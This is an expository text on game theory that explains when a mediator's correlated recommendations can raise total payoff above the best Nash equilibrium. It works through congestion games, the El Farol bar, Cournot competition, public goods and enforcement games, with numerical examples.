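Player 1 chooses a₁ or a₂, player 2 chooses b₁ or b₂, and player 3 chooses c₁ or c₂. Write p, q and h for the probabilities of a₁, b₁ and c₁. When players randomise independently, their expected gains from choosing the first action instead of the second are:

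- h − q for player 1
- (1 − h)(7p − 3) for player 2
- (1 − q)(1 − 2p) for player 3

In every Nash equilibrium, players 2 and 3 always choose b₁ and c₁, so everyone gets 0. If p is above 3/7, player 2 strictly prefers b₁, so q is 1. If p is below 1/2, player 3 strictly prefers c₁, so h is 1. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions, so at least one of q and h is 1. If only h were 1, player 1 would choose a₁ and player 3 would then prefer c₂, contradicting h = 1. If only q were 1, player 1 would choose a₂ and player 2 would then prefer b₂, contradicting q = 1. So q and h must both be 1.

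The mediator needs only two fair coins. The first picks a₁ or a₂ for player 1, and the second decides whether players 2 and 3 are told b₂ and c₁ or b₁ and c₂. Player 1 sees neither the second coin nor its effects, and gets 3 on average from either action. Player 2 gets 2 on average by obeying b₁ and 1.5 by disobeying it, and is indifferent when told b₂. Player 3 is always indifferent. The four equally likely totals are 2, 2, 8 and 5, so welfare is 17/4, and the mediation value is infinite.

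### Congestion games with payoffs

The unbounded examples above have carefully arranged payoff tables. Ashlagi and colleagues also studied simple congestion games, which have a more familiar structure. Each player chooses one facility, such as a road or a server, and gets a payoff that depends only on how many players chose the same one. They proved the following:

| Players | Facilities | Payoff per user as more players join | Mediation value |
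|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | any pattern | 4/3 |
| 2 | any number | any pattern | at most 2 |
| 2 | any number | never rises | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | never rises | unbounded |
| any number | 2 | constant or falling in a straight line | at most 1.618 |

The value is 1 when there are two players and payoffs never rise with crowding, because one of two cases must hold for the facility that pays a lone user most. If sharing it still pays more than being alone at any other facility, both players choose it whatever the mediator recommends. Otherwise, one player can take it while the other takes the best remaining facility, which is a Nash equilibrium, and no outcome has a higher total payoff.

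In one three-player game from the family that Ashlagi and colleagues use, each player chooses one of two facilities. Facility 1 gives a payoff of 10,000 to a lone user, 4 each to two users and 3.99 each to three. Facility 2 gives 4.01 to a lone user and nothing to anyone who shares it. In the pure Nash equilibria, two players use facility 1 and one uses facility 2, for a total payoff of 12.01. The best mixed equilibrium has a total payoff of about 12.2.

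By direct calculation, a simple lottery achieves welfare of 36.9, three times the best Nash figure. In 400 cases out of 401, the mediator sends one randomly chosen player to facility 2 and the others to facility 1. In the remaining case, the mediator sends two players to facility 2, and the third gets the 10,000 for being alone at facility 1. A player sent to facility 2 is 200 times as likely to be alone there as to share it. Compared with switching, obeying gains 0.02 when alone and loses 4 when sharing, so both choices give the same expected payoff. A player sent to facility 1 gets at least 4 there and would get nothing at facility 2. If ε replaces 0.01 in these payoffs, the 10,000 becomes 1/ε² and its probability is about ε/4, so the lottery's welfare grows without limit as ε shrinks.

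The welfare gap in this family is small when measured as a difference. With payoffs rescaled so that the jackpot is 1, the mediator adds about 0.0025 to welfare in the numerical example, and this gain shrinks to zero as ε does. The mediation value is still unbounded because the best Nash welfare shrinks even faster on this scale. In the two-player game with three actions, by contrast, the mediator could secure nearly the whole jackpot.

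Sudden drops like the one from 10,000 to 4 cannot occur when payoffs fall linearly with the number of users. For two facilities with linear payoffs and any number of players, Ashlagi and colleagues proved that the ratio is at most (1 + √5)/2, about 1.618. Their best example reaches 9/8. It has three players, a facility f that pays each user 24, 12 or 0 when it has one, two or three users, and a facility g that always pays each user 8. The best Nash welfare is 32, with two players at f. The mediator chooses at random among the six assignments that use both facilities, so f is equally likely to have one user or two. A player sent to g would also get 8 on average at f, and so has no reason to switch. Average welfare is 36, which is 9/8 of the best Nash welfare.

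Adding players to this example narrows the gap between 9/8 and 1.618. The following figures come from direct calculation, not a published study. With n players, let f pay each of its k users (2n − 3)(n − k), and let g always pay n − 1. For n = 3, this is the example above with every payoff divided by 4. For n = 4, f pays 15, 10, 5 or 0 and g pays 3. The best Nash welfare is then 18, with three players at f. The mediator sends two random players to f with probability 3/7 and three with probability 4/7. A player who hears "g" thinks there is a 3/5 chance that two others are at f and a 2/5 chance that three are, so switching to f would pay 3 on average, the same as g. Welfare is 150/7, or about 21.4, and the ratio is 25/21, or 1.19. For general n, the corresponding lottery gives a ratio of

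1 + (n − 2)²/((n − 1)(3n − 5)),

which approaches 4/3 as n grows. The mediation value for two facilities with linear payoffs therefore lies between 4/3 and 1.618.

### Congestion games with costs

In *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria*, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005) studied congestion games in which each facility's cost per user rises linearly with the number of users. A player in these games may need several facilities at once, such as all the roads on a route. They proved that the price of stability is at most 1.6 for both Nash and correlated equilibria, and that it comes close to 1.577 in some games.

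Christodoulou and Koutsoupias base their upper bound on a potential, a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's own cost whenever that player alone switches strategies. Suppose players start from the outcome with the lowest total cost and switch one at a time, each lowering their own cost. The potential falls with every switch until no player can gain by switching, so the players reach a Nash equilibrium whose potential is no higher than at the start. This fact and the equilibrium condition together limit the equilibrium's total cost.

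In the games behind the figure of 1.577, every player has one strategy that is best whatever the others do, so a mediator cannot change the outcome. Nearly all of the worst possible loss in this class is therefore loss that only enforcement can remove. Mitsche, Saad and Saia (2013) infer in *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game* that the mediation value in linear congestion games is at most 1.015, which is 1.6 divided by 1.577. This does not follow, because both figures are worst cases across the class, and a mediator may help more in a game where the overall loss is smaller.

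The three-player example with a ratio of 9/8 is a counterexample. Subtracting its payoffs from 36 turns them into costs, so that one facility costs each of its k users 12k and the other costs each user 28 regardless of how many use it. The best Nash equilibrium then has a total cost of 76 and the best correlated equilibrium 72, for a ratio of 19/18, or about 1.056. The proof by Christodoulou and Koutsoupias still implies that the ratio is at most 1.6 in every game, because no mediator can bring the total cost below that of the best outcome.

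### Rankings and a crowded bar

Brandt, Fischer and colleagues (2008), in *Ranking Games*, studied games whose outcomes rank the players from first to last. Coming first pays 1, coming last pays 0, and a higher place never pays less than a lower one. With two players, or when players care only about winning, the total is always 1, so the mediation value is 1. In general, with n players, the total is at least 1, because someone comes first, and at most n − 1, because someone comes last, so the ratio between two totals cannot exceed n − 1. According to Mitsche and colleagues, Brandt and colleagues proved that the mediation value reaches this limit for more than three players, and for three players if at least one has more than two actions. The enforcement value reaches it for any number of players above two.

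Mitsche and colleagues studied a game based on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is unpleasant when too crowded. In their extended version, it is also unpleasant when too empty. The population is so large that no single person affects attendance. Staying at home costs 1. In one example, going costs 2.01 if nobody else goes. This cost falls steadily to 0 as attendance rises to 99%, then climbs to 1 if everyone goes.

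In every Nash equilibrium of this example, the average cost is at least 1. If going to the bar cost less than staying home, more people would go until crowding raised the cost of going to 1. In the best arrangement, 99% of people go and 1% stay home, for an average cost of 0.01, but those at home would rather go.

The mediator tells everyone to stay at home on about 1% of nights and recommends the ideal split on all others. People told to stay do not know which kind of night it is. They face a 1/2.01 chance that the bar is empty, so going would cost them 1 on average, the same as staying. The average cost falls from 1 to about 0.02, and the mediation value is about 51. Mitsche and colleagues make this value as large as they like by moving the ideal attendance closer to 100% and adjusting the other numbers to match. They also prove that a mediator cannot help if going to an empty bar costs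 no more than staying at home, because an empty bar then deters no one.

Mitsche and colleagues report a similar effect in a game about a virus. Players on a square grid either lose 1 by inoculating or risk losing L to infection. The virus starts at a random player and spreads through uninoculated neighbours. With n players, the mediation value grows in proportion to the cube root of n/L, while the enforcement value stays below a constant. In large populations, advice can therefore remove most of the avoidable loss.

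### When the mediator gives bad advice

All these results assume a mediator who picks the best correlated equilibrium. Bradonjić, Ercal and colleagues (2014) asked in *The Price of Mediation* how much harm an incompetent or self-interested mediator can do while still giving advice that players want to follow. The price of mediation is at most 1 when measured in payoffs and at least 1 when measured in costs, and values further from 1 mean more harm.

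For two players with two actions each, the price of mediation can get arbitrarily close to 2/3 with payoffs and to 2 with costs, but cannot reach either. The payoff example uses the same family of Chicken games that gives the mediation value of 4/3, in different units. If the mediator replaces the recommendation that both drivers swerve with one that both dare, welfare is 2(x + 1)/3, compared with x in the mixed equilibrium. The ratio is 4/5 for x = 5 and approaches 2/3 as x grows.

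In larger games, the harm has no limit. Bradonjić and colleagues give a two-player game with three actions each whose only Nash equilibrium costs both players nothing. If a mediator recommends that outcome one time in 15 and suitably divides the other recommendations among five worse outcomes, both players still obey, and the average total cost is 3.6.

A mediator cannot cause this kind of harm in games where each player picks one facility and costs rise linearly, because the price of mediation is exactly 1. Bradonjić and colleagues construct a Nash equilibrium in which every player uses the same mixed strategy and has the same expected cost, m. Under any mediator, a player who hears a recommendation can work out the expected number of other players at each facility. These numbers add up to n − 1, as they do in the Nash equilibrium, so at least one facility used in that equilibrium must have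 no more expected users than it has in the equilibrium. Because costs are linear, only the expected number of users matters, and switching to that facility would have an expected cost of at most m. The expected cost of obeying the mediator must therefore also be at most m.

If costs level off as crowding increases, the worst correlated equilibrium can be worse than the worst Nash equilibrium, but by a factor of at most 4. If costs rise ever more steeply, the factor can grow exponentially with the number of players.

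## When correlation cannot raise total payoff

In many standard games, the best correlated equilibrium has the same total payoff as the best Nash equilibrium. This happens if every outcome has the same total payoff, if the game has only one correlated equilibrium, or if the outcome with the highest total is a Nash equilibrium. It also happens in two-player games whose incentives match those of a zero-sum game, even if the total varies.

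### Games with a fixed total

When players divide a fixed sum, the total payoff is the same in every outcome, so no mediator can raise it. A mediator may still change how the sum is divided. Suppose a third person, who has no choices to make, pays the two drivers' winnings in Chicken. The three payoffs always add up to zero, but the three-card lottery raises the drivers' expected total from 6 to 20/3, and the third person pays the difference.

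In a two-player zero-sum game, a mediator cannot change the total payoff or how it is divided. Player 1 has a mixed strategy that guarantees an average payoff of at least some number v, and player 2 has one that guarantees at least −v. In any coarse correlated equilibrium, each player must get at least their guaranteed amount, or they would do better to opt out and use that strategy. Since the two payoffs add up to zero, player 1 gets exactly v and player 2 gets exactly −v. *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (MacQueen, 2023) also shows that if both players randomise independently, using each action as often as the mediator recommends it, the result is a Nash equilibrium.

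### Games with only one correlated equilibrium

If a game has only one correlated equilibrium, that equilibrium is also its only Nash equilibrium. The simplest case is a game like the prisoner's dilemma, where each player has a dominant action, one that is strictly better than their other actions whatever anyone else does.

A game can have a unique correlated equilibrium even if no player has a dominant action. In Cournot competition, for example, firms choose how much of the same good to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms produce at no cost and the price is 12 minus total output. In the Nash equilibrium, which is also the only correlated equilibrium, each firm produces 4, the price is 4 and total profit is 32. If each produced 3, the price would be 6 and total profit would be 36.

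A mediator cannot recover any of the missing profit. If a firm expects the other to produce e on average, its best output is 6 − e/2, so neither firm will obey a recommendation above 6. Each firm therefore expects the other to produce between 0 and 6, and its own best output is between 3 and 6. Repeating the argument narrows the range to between 3 and 4.5, then to between 3.75 and 4.5, and eventually to 4, the only recommendation both firms will obey.

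With three or more firms this argument fails, because the others' combined output can vary too much for the range to shrink. Ui (2008), in *Correlated equilibrium and concave games*, uses a different argument that works for any number of firms. Let dᵢ be the difference between the output recommended to firm i and its Nash output, and let D be the sum of these differences. Suppose firm i responds to every recommendation by moving a small fraction t of the way towards its Nash output. Its profit changes by approximately t(dᵢ² + dᵢD). Added up over all firms, the change is

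t(Σ dᵢ² + D²),

which is positive unless every firm hears its Nash output. If the mediator ever recommends anything else, at least one firm therefore gains on average by moving, and the distribution is not a correlated equilibrium.

Ui recounts that Liu proved the result in 1996 for Cournot competition with linear demand. Neyman (1997), in *Correlated equilibrium and potential games*, extended it to every game with a smooth, strictly concave potential in which each player chooses from a bounded, continuous range of actions. Here the potential tracks changes in a player's payoff instead of their cost. If the potential is concave but not strictly concave, the game may have several correlated equilibria. Each is a lottery among outcomes that maximise the potential, and all of those outcomes are Nash equilibria, so the mediator still cannot raise the total above that of the best Nash equilibrium.

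Neyman's theorem requires a concave potential, so it does not apply to Chicken. Chicken has a potential, equal to 1 when exactly one driver dares and 0 otherwise, but it is not concave when the drivers choose probabilities of daring. The expected potential is 1 at each pure equilibrium and 1/2 halfway between them, where a concave function would be at least 1.

Ui replaced the concave potential with a weaker condition that does not require a potential at all. Let uᵢ′(x) be the rate at which player i's payoff rises as that player's own action increases, starting from outcome x. A game in which actions are numbers from bounded ranges and payoffs are smooth has a unique correlated equilibrium if, for any two different outcomes x and y,

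Σ [uᵢ′(x) − uᵢ′(y)] · (xᵢ − yᵢ) < 0.

Rudov and colleagues summarise this line of work as covering games in which each payoff is concave in the player's own action, but Ui's condition is stronger. Consider Chicken with payoffs of 4, 5, 1 and 0, where each driver chooses a probability p of daring and incurs a penalty of 0.1p². Each payoff is strictly concave in the driver's own choice, but for the outcomes (1, 0) and (0, 1), Ui's sum is 3.6, so the condition fails. By direct calculation, the three-card lottery is still a correlated equilibrium and has a total payoff of 6.6, while the best Nash equilibrium has 5.9. Concavity in a player's own action limits how that player responds to a given expectation about the others, but it does not stop the players from settling on very different actions.

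A similar result holds when the population is so large that no individual affects the total. In *Correlated Equilibria in Large Anonymous Bayesian Games* (2021), Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala consider such games with a convex potential, using costs instead of payoffs. Every coarse correlated equilibrium is then a mixture of ordinary equilibria, all of which have the same costs. This result does not apply to the El Farol bar because the cost of going falls as attendance rises from zero, which makes the potential non-convex.

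*Is having a unique equilibrium robust?* (Viossat, 2009) proves that a finite game with a unique correlated equilibrium still has a unique one after any sufficiently small change in payoffs. Small enough errors in payoff estimates therefore do not affect uniqueness.

### Games whose best outcome is a Nash equilibrium

If the outcome with the highest total payoff is a Nash equilibrium, the mediator cannot raise the total, even if the game has many other equilibria. This is true of the road crossing and some of the two-player congestion games. It is also true of any game in which all players receive the same payoff, because nobody can gain by switching away from the outcome where that payoff is highest.

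Vetta's basic utility games, introduced in 2002, extend this idea to players with different payoffs. A function assigns a social value to every outcome, and each player's payoff is the amount by which their participation increases that value. Suppose two food trucks choose between a beach with 100 customers and a park with 60, and social value is the number of customers served. If they split up, they serve 160 people and their payoffs are 100 and 60. If both go to the beach, they serve 100 people, but each has a payoff of 0 because the other would serve all 100 alone.

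The outcome with the highest social value is always a Nash equilibrium in these games. The social value without a given player does not depend on that player's action, so when the player switches actions, their payoff changes by exactly as much as social value does. However, social value may include benefits to people who are not players. When both trucks are at the beach, social value is 100 but the trucks' payoffs add up to 0. The argument therefore rules out a gap in the players' total payoff only if the outcome with the highest social value also gives them the highest total, as it does for the two trucks.

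### Zero-sum incentives with a varying total

Two games are strategically equivalent if one can be turned into the other by multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and then adding an amount that depends only on what the other players do:

vᵢ(s) = cᵢ · uᵢ(s) + bᵢ(s₋ᵢ), with cᵢ > 0.

Neither step changes a player's incentives. The added amount does not depend on the player's own action, so it cancels in every incentive constraint, as the tens added to every payoff in Chicken do. The two games therefore have the same Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) uses the term "nonstrategic" for the part of the payoffs that can be removed this way.

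Strategic equivalence does not preserve total payoff. In Aumann's prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player must pay a charge of 6 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects:

| Outcome | Original payoffs | Payoffs after the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | −4, −4 |
| Only player 1 defects | 6, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Only player 2 defects | 0, 6 | −1, 0 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

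No player can affect their own charge, so defecting is still better by the same margin. But mutual defection now has the highest total payoff instead of the lowest.

*Strategically zero-sum games* (Moulin and Vial, 1978) studies two-player games that have the same incentives as a zero-sum game. In a contest, for example, two players spend effort to win shares of a prize worth 1, and each player's payoff is their share minus their own effort. Adding the opponent's effort to each payoff does not change either player's incentives, and the two payoffs then always add up to 1. The original payoffs add up to 1 minus the combined effort, so their total varies.

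In a strategically zero-sum game, no correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium has a higher total payoff than the best Nash equilibrium. If the players in a coarse correlated equilibrium instead randomise independently, each using every action as often as before, the result is a Nash equilibrium of the equivalent zero-sum game with the same payoffs. Returning to the original game adds an amount to each player's payoff that depends only on the opponent's action. Its average depends only on how often the opponent uses each action, so it is the same with or without the mediator. Every coarse correlated equilibrium therefore gives each player the same payoff as some Nash equilibrium.

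In the standard two-player contest, each player's share of the prize equals their share of the combined effort. Each spends 1/4 of the prize's value in the Nash equilibrium, for a total payoff of 1/2. Both would benefit if they both spent less, but no mediator can arrange this. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg also consider contests in which shares are proportional to effort raised to a power r. For r up to 2, each player spends r/4 in equilibrium. At r = 1.9, the players together spend 95% of the prize's value, and a mediator still cannot raise their total payoff.

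Moulin and Vial also proved a converse for games with a completely mixed Nash equilibrium, in which both players use every available action with positive probability. Among these games, the strategically zero-sum ones are exactly those in which no completely mixed equilibrium can be improved by a broad family of correlation schemes that includes Aumann's. Chicken is not strategically zero-sum, since the three-card lottery improves on its mixed equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma is not strategically zero-sum either, but the converse doesn't apply to it because it has no completely mixed equilibrium.

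### Committing before the recommendation

A game with only one correlated equilibrium can have many coarse correlated equilibria, because in the coarse version players commit before hearing the mediator's recommendation and cannot react to it. In the Cournot example with two firms, a mediator could toss a coin to decide which firm produces 5 and which produces 3. The price is always 4, so each firm earns 16 on average, and neither could earn more by committing to a fixed output instead. But a firm told to produce 5 would rather produce 4.5, so the coin toss is not a correlated equilibrium.

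This lottery leaves total profit at 32. Ray and Sen Gupta (2013) identified a family of such lotteries centred on the Nash outcome in *Coarse correlated equilibria in linear duopoly games*. *Robust Quantitative Comparative Statics for a Multimarket Paradox* (2013) proves that in a class of Cournot games with linear prices, every coarse correlated equilibrium keeps total output in each market at its Nash level.

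In other games, commitment does raise the total. In *Improving Nash by coarse correlation*, Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta (2014) studied two-player games with quadratic payoffs and concave potentials, where correlated equilibria cannot improve on Nash but coarse correlated equilibria can. One of their applications is the provision of a public good. The following example illustrates it with numbers calculated directly.

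Two neighbours contribute to a shared project. If they contribute X units in total, each gets a benefit of 10X − X² and pays 8 for every unit they contribute themselves. In every Nash equilibrium X is 1, because a neighbour's marginal benefit, 10 − 2X, then equals the cost of 8. The total payoff at X = 1 is 10, while the highest possible total is 18, at X = 3. The game's potential function is 2X − X², which is concave, so by Neyman's theorem every correlated equilibrium also has X = 1 and a total payoff of 10.

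Suppose a mediator tosses a coin to choose one neighbour, who contributes 2 while the other contributes nothing. The total payoff is 16. A neighbour who commits to this plan gets 0 when chosen and 16 otherwise, for an average of 8. A neighbour who opts out and always contributes z gets 8 − z² on average, so opting out never raises their average payoff. Once chosen, a neighbour would get 1 instead of 0 by contributing 1 instead of 2, but they have already committed to contributing 2.

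The plan works because someone who opts out cannot time their contributions. Giving nothing leaves the project without contributions half the time, while giving a fixed amount means also contributing when the other neighbour already is. The lottery's total payoff is 1.6 times the Nash total and recovers three quarters of the shortfall, the most any coarse correlated equilibrium can achieve. With quadratic payoffs, finding the best such equilibrium involves only three averages: a player's contribution, its square, and the product of the two players' contributions.

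The gain from correlation can also be tiny. *Coarse Correlated Equilibria in an Abatement Game* (Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta, 2014) analyses two countries that choose how much to cut emissions. If total abatement is Q, each country's payoff is Q − 2Q² minus the square of its own abatement. The total payoff is 0.22 in the Nash equilibrium, about 0.2212 in the best coarse correlated equilibrium, and about 0.2222 in the best outcome. Correlation therefore adds only 0.5%, although this is just over half of the possible gain. The paper's general formula implies that the gain never reaches 0.6% in any two-country game of this form.

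In the best plan, one country abates about 0.122 and the other about 0.089, and a lottery decides which country does which, so total abatement is constant. A country that opts out and chooses a fixed level makes the total fluctuate, which lowers its expected benefit because the benefit function is concave. A country that obeys has a fluctuating cost instead. The lottery helps only if the benefit function curves more sharply than the cost function, so that a fluctuating total hurts a country more than a fluctuating cost does.

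A mediator might also care more about abatement than about the countries' payoffs. For the same two-country game, *Equilibrium design in an n-player quadratic game* (Dokka, Moulin and colleagues, 2023) gives a coarse correlated equilibrium that raises abatement by 53% but lowers payoffs by about 35%. If payoffs must not fall below the Nash level, abatement can rise by at most 11.5%.

### Enforcement games

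Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg worked out when advance commitment leaves only one possible outcome. They define an enforcement game as one with a particular outcome s* that meets three conditions:

- Every player gets 0 at s*.
- A player who sticks to their part of s* gets at least 0, whatever the others do.
- The players' total payoff is negative at every other outcome.

No lottery that includes other outcomes can be a coarse correlated equilibrium of such a game. The lottery's expected total payoff is negative, so at least one player gets less than 0 on average, and that player could guarantee themselves at least 0 by opting out and playing their part of s*.

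Strategic equivalence extends this result to many more games. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg proved that a finite game has a unique coarse correlated equilibrium in which nobody randomises if and only if it is strategically equivalent to an enforcement game. In terms of the original payoffs, there must be positive weights wᵢ such that, for every outcome s other than s*,

Σ wᵢ · [uᵢ(s) − uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ)] < 0.

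Each bracket is player i's payoff at s minus the payoff they would get by switching alone to their part of s*. In a symmetric game, all the weights can be set to 1. The prisoner's dilemma passes the test, and its enforcement game has the after-charge payoffs shown in the table above.

Their parking example passes without dominant actions. Two drivers can each pay 10 to park or park illegally at one of three spots on a circular road. An inspector starts at a random spot, goes round the loop and fines only the first illegal parker found. With a fine of 24, the expected losses are:

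| Outcome | Driver 1 loses | Driver 2 loses | Sum in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Only driver 1 pays | 10 | 24 | −14 |
| Neither pays, same spot | 12 | 12 | −4 |
| Neither pays, driver 2 one spot further along | 16 | 8 | −4 |

The remaining outcomes are the same as these with the drivers or spots swapped, so their sums are the same. Paying is not dominant, because a driver who parks illegally just after another illegal parker on the inspector's route loses only 8. But the sum is negative whenever either driver doesn't pay, so the only coarse correlated equilibrium is for both to pay. With a fine of 18, the sum when neither pays is +2 and the test fails. The game then has another Nash equilibrium, in which both drivers park illegally, each choosing a spot independently at random, and lose 9 each on average.

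Only a narrow class of games has a unique coarse correlated equilibrium that is mixed. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg show that in these games exactly two players randomise, each between two actions, and their interaction has the structure of matching pennies, where one wants their choices to match and the other wants them to differ.

An intermediary who can direct the other players to punish anyone who opts out can achieve more. In the prisoner's dilemma, the intermediary can sustain mutual cooperation by having one player defect if the other opts out. In the parking game with a fine of 24, punishment cannot change the outcome because a driver who pays loses exactly 10 whatever the other does. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove that even this intermediary is powerless exactly when rescaling each player's payoffs and adding a constant to them turns the game into an enforcement game.

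## Why equilibria with three or more randomising players can be improved

A mediator cannot improve the outcome of a game that has only one correlated equilibrium. Rudov and colleagues proved that in every such game either nobody randomises or exactly two players do. This follows from a broader theorem that when three or more players randomise in a Nash equilibrium, their actions can almost always be correlated slightly without breaking any incentive constraint. In almost every game, a mediator can use such correlation to raise the total payoff.

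### Corners of the polytope

The corners of a polytope are its extreme points, meaning points that do not lie between two other points of the polytope. A Nash equilibrium that is not a corner of the polytope of correlated equilibria is therefore the midpoint of two other correlated equilibria. Total payoff is linear in the probabilities, so either one of those two has a higher total than the Nash equilibrium, or all three have the same total.

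The theorem concerns regular equilibria. In a regular equilibrium, every action a player leaves unused pays strictly less than the actions the player uses. The equations that make players indifferent also determine their probabilities robustly, so a small change in payoffs moves the equilibrium only slightly. Harsanyi proved in 1973 that every Nash equilibrium of a generic game is regular. "Generic" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible payoffs, so a game with randomly drawn payoffs has zero probability of being an exception.

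Rudov and colleagues proved that a regular Nash equilibrium is an extreme point of the set of correlated equilibria if and only if at most two players randomise.

*On the geometry of Nash equilibria and correlated equilibria* (Nau, Gomez Canovas and Hansen, 2004) had already shown that all Nash equilibria lie on the boundary of the polytope, but a boundary point can be in the middle of an edge or face. *Structure of Extreme Correlated Equilibria* (Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2010) also pointed to a three-player poker game, analysed by Nash, whose only Nash equilibrium has irrational probabilities. That equilibrium cannot be a corner, because the game's payoffs are rational and each corner solves linear equations with rational coefficients, so every corner has rational probabilities.

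### More outcomes than constraints

*Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier*, by Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues, analyses a game in which three players sit in a circle and each chooses heads or tails. A player who matches the left-hand neighbour gets 0. A player who doesn't match gets 1 for choosing heads and M for choosing tails, where M is at least 1. If M is 9, each player chooses heads with probability 1/10 in the only Nash equilibrium, so heads and tails both give an average payoff of 0.9. The average total payoff for the three players is 2.7.

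Now suppose a mediator changes the probabilities of the eight outcomes by small amounts, and that both this change and its exact opposite give correlated equilibria. The changes must satisfy seven linear equations:

- They must add up to zero, which is one equation.
- Each player must remain exactly indifferent after hearing "heads" and after hearing "tails", which is six equations. If a change made obeying strictly better, the opposite change would make it strictly worse.

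Seven equations of this kind in eight unknowns always have a nonzero solution. The Nash equilibrium therefore lies between two other correlated equilibria.

In this game, one solution adds 0.001 to the probability of each outcome with an even number of heads and subtracts 0.001 from each outcome with an odd number. Any combination of choices by two players occurs in one even and one odd outcome, so the changes cancel and every pair of players behaves as before. The three choices are no longer independent, because the three players now never all choose heads. But each player cares about only one neighbour's choice, so no incentive changes.

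If n players each randomise between two actions, there are 2ⁿ outcomes and 2n + 1 equations, so the probabilities can move in at least 2ⁿ − 2n − 1 independent directions. That is 1 direction for three players, 7 for four and 1,003 for ten. When every player has two actions, a corner gives positive probability to at most 2n + 1 outcomes, while an equilibrium in which everyone randomises uses all 2ⁿ. With three players, such an equilibrium uses 8 outcomes and a corner can use at most 7, so the equilibrium is not a corner. The count does not rule out a corner for two players, because the equilibrium uses only 4 outcomes and the limit is 5.

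A different argument shows that a regular equilibrium with two randomising players is always a corner. Any allowed change must keep player 1 indifferent after each recommendation. In a regular equilibrium, only one mixture of player 2's actions makes player 1 indifferent, so player 1 must expect that same mixture whatever the mediator recommends. The recommendations then carry no information, so the two players act independently and the probabilities are those of the original Nash equilibrium. With a third player, indifference restricts only the joint distribution of the two opponents' actions, and many joint distributions can satisfy it.

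The count can fail if one player uses many more actions than the others. Suppose three players use 4, 2 and 2 actions. There are 16 outcomes, but a player with k actions contributes k(k − 1) equations, so there are 1 + 12 + 2 + 2 = 17 equations. Rudov and colleagues exclude such cases with an inequality that every regular equilibrium satisfies. If player i uses kᵢ actions, then

kᵢ − 1 ≤ Σ (kⱼ − 1), summed over the other players j.

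The left-hand side is the number of equations needed to make player i indifferent among kᵢ actions. The right-hand side is the number of probabilities the other players can freely vary. If three players randomise among 4, 2 and 2 actions, player 1's indifference requires three equations, but the other players have only two free probabilities. All three equations can hold only through a coincidence in the payoffs, and the equilibrium would not be regular. With 3, 2 and 2 actions, the inequality holds, and there are 12 outcomes and 11 equations. Rudov and colleagues prove that outcomes outnumber equations whenever the inequality holds and three or more players randomise.

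### Raising the total and raising every payoff

Moving the probabilities in an allowed direction does not always change the total payoff. In the heads-and-tails game, shifting probability between even and odd outcomes leaves the total at 2.7, because each payoff depends on only two players' choices. Rudov and colleagues prove that such ties are exceptional, and that in a generic game every Nash equilibrium in which more than two players randomise has a lower total payoff than some correlated equilibrium.

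Their proof adds small amounts to each player's payoffs that depend only on the other players' actions, which gives a strategically equivalent game. If moving along a direction left the total payoff unchanged before, a tiny adjustment usually makes the total change. Moving one way then raises the total and moving the opposite way lowers it, so the Nash equilibrium is neither the best nor the worst outcome that a mediator can arrange.

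With four or more randomising players, such an adjustment can always break the tie. With exactly three, it fails in some special games, including the heads-and-tails game. It fails there because the added amounts depend on two players' actions, and the shift leaves the joint behaviour of every pair unchanged.

A higher total may still leave some players worse off. Rudov and colleagues also prove that if at least 8 + log₂ n players randomise in a Nash equilibrium of a generic n-player game, some correlated equilibrium gives every player a strictly higher payoff, including those who do not randomise. Eighteen randomising players are enough in a game with 1,024 players, and 28 are enough with a million. The threshold rises slowly because raising n payoffs at once requires about n independent directions, and each extra randomising player roughly doubles the number available.

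### Improving one equilibrium and beating the best one

These theorems compare correlated equilibria with one particular Nash equilibrium, which may not be the best one. Suppose three friends each choose between two cafés, and each gets 1 if all three meet and 0 otherwise. In one Nash equilibrium, each friend tosses a fair coin. They meet a quarter of the time, for a total payoff of 0.75. A mediator can improve on this, but the friends can also do so without one by always going to the same café. That is also a Nash equilibrium, and its total of 3 is the highest possible, so the mediation value is 1.

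In a generic game, a mediator can beat every Nash equilibrium if three or more players randomise in the best one. The heads-and-tails game is not generic, but a mediator can beat its only Nash equilibrium by a wide margin. Kleinberg and colleagues give a simple plan: choose one player at random to play heads and tell the other two to play tails. With M = 9, the incentives are as follows:

- A player who hears "heads" knows that the neighbour will play tails. Obeying pays 1 and disobeying pays 0.
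- A player who hears "tails" thinks the neighbour is equally likely to play heads or tails. Obeying pays 4.5 on average and disobeying pays 0.5.

The total is always 10, the most that any outcome gives, and the mediation value is 10/2.7, or about 3.7. For general M, the mediation value is (M + 1)²/(3M), which grows without limit as M increases.

Conversely, a Nash equilibrium can be a corner and still have a lower total payoff than the best correlated equilibrium, as all three Nash equilibria of Chicken do. Each corner is the only optimum for some linear objective, but that objective need not be total payoff. For example, the mixed equilibrium of Chicken is the only correlated equilibrium that maximises the probability that both drivers do the same thing.

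Even in two-player games, Nash equilibria can be a minority of the corners. Stein and colleagues study zero-sum games in which each player picks one of 2n numbers, n of them positive and n negative, and one player pays the other the product. In these games, n⁴ corners are Nash equilibria, while the total number of corners grows factorially with n. All corners of a zero-sum game give the same total payoff, but in other games the highest total may be at a corner that players cannot reach by randomising independently.

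### A crowd that can be too small or too large

Rudov and colleagues also analyse a game with a large population, in which a mediator beats every Nash equilibrium. Suppose n people each decide whether to go to a festival that is dull when nearly empty and unpleasant when packed. Staying at home pays 0. Going pays f(θ), where θ is the share of people who go. In their numerical example,

f(θ) = 8θ(1 − θ) − 1.

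The payoff from going is −1 if almost nobody goes or if everyone does, and 1 if half the population goes. Going is better than staying at home when θ, the fraction of the population that goes, is between about 0.15 and 0.85.

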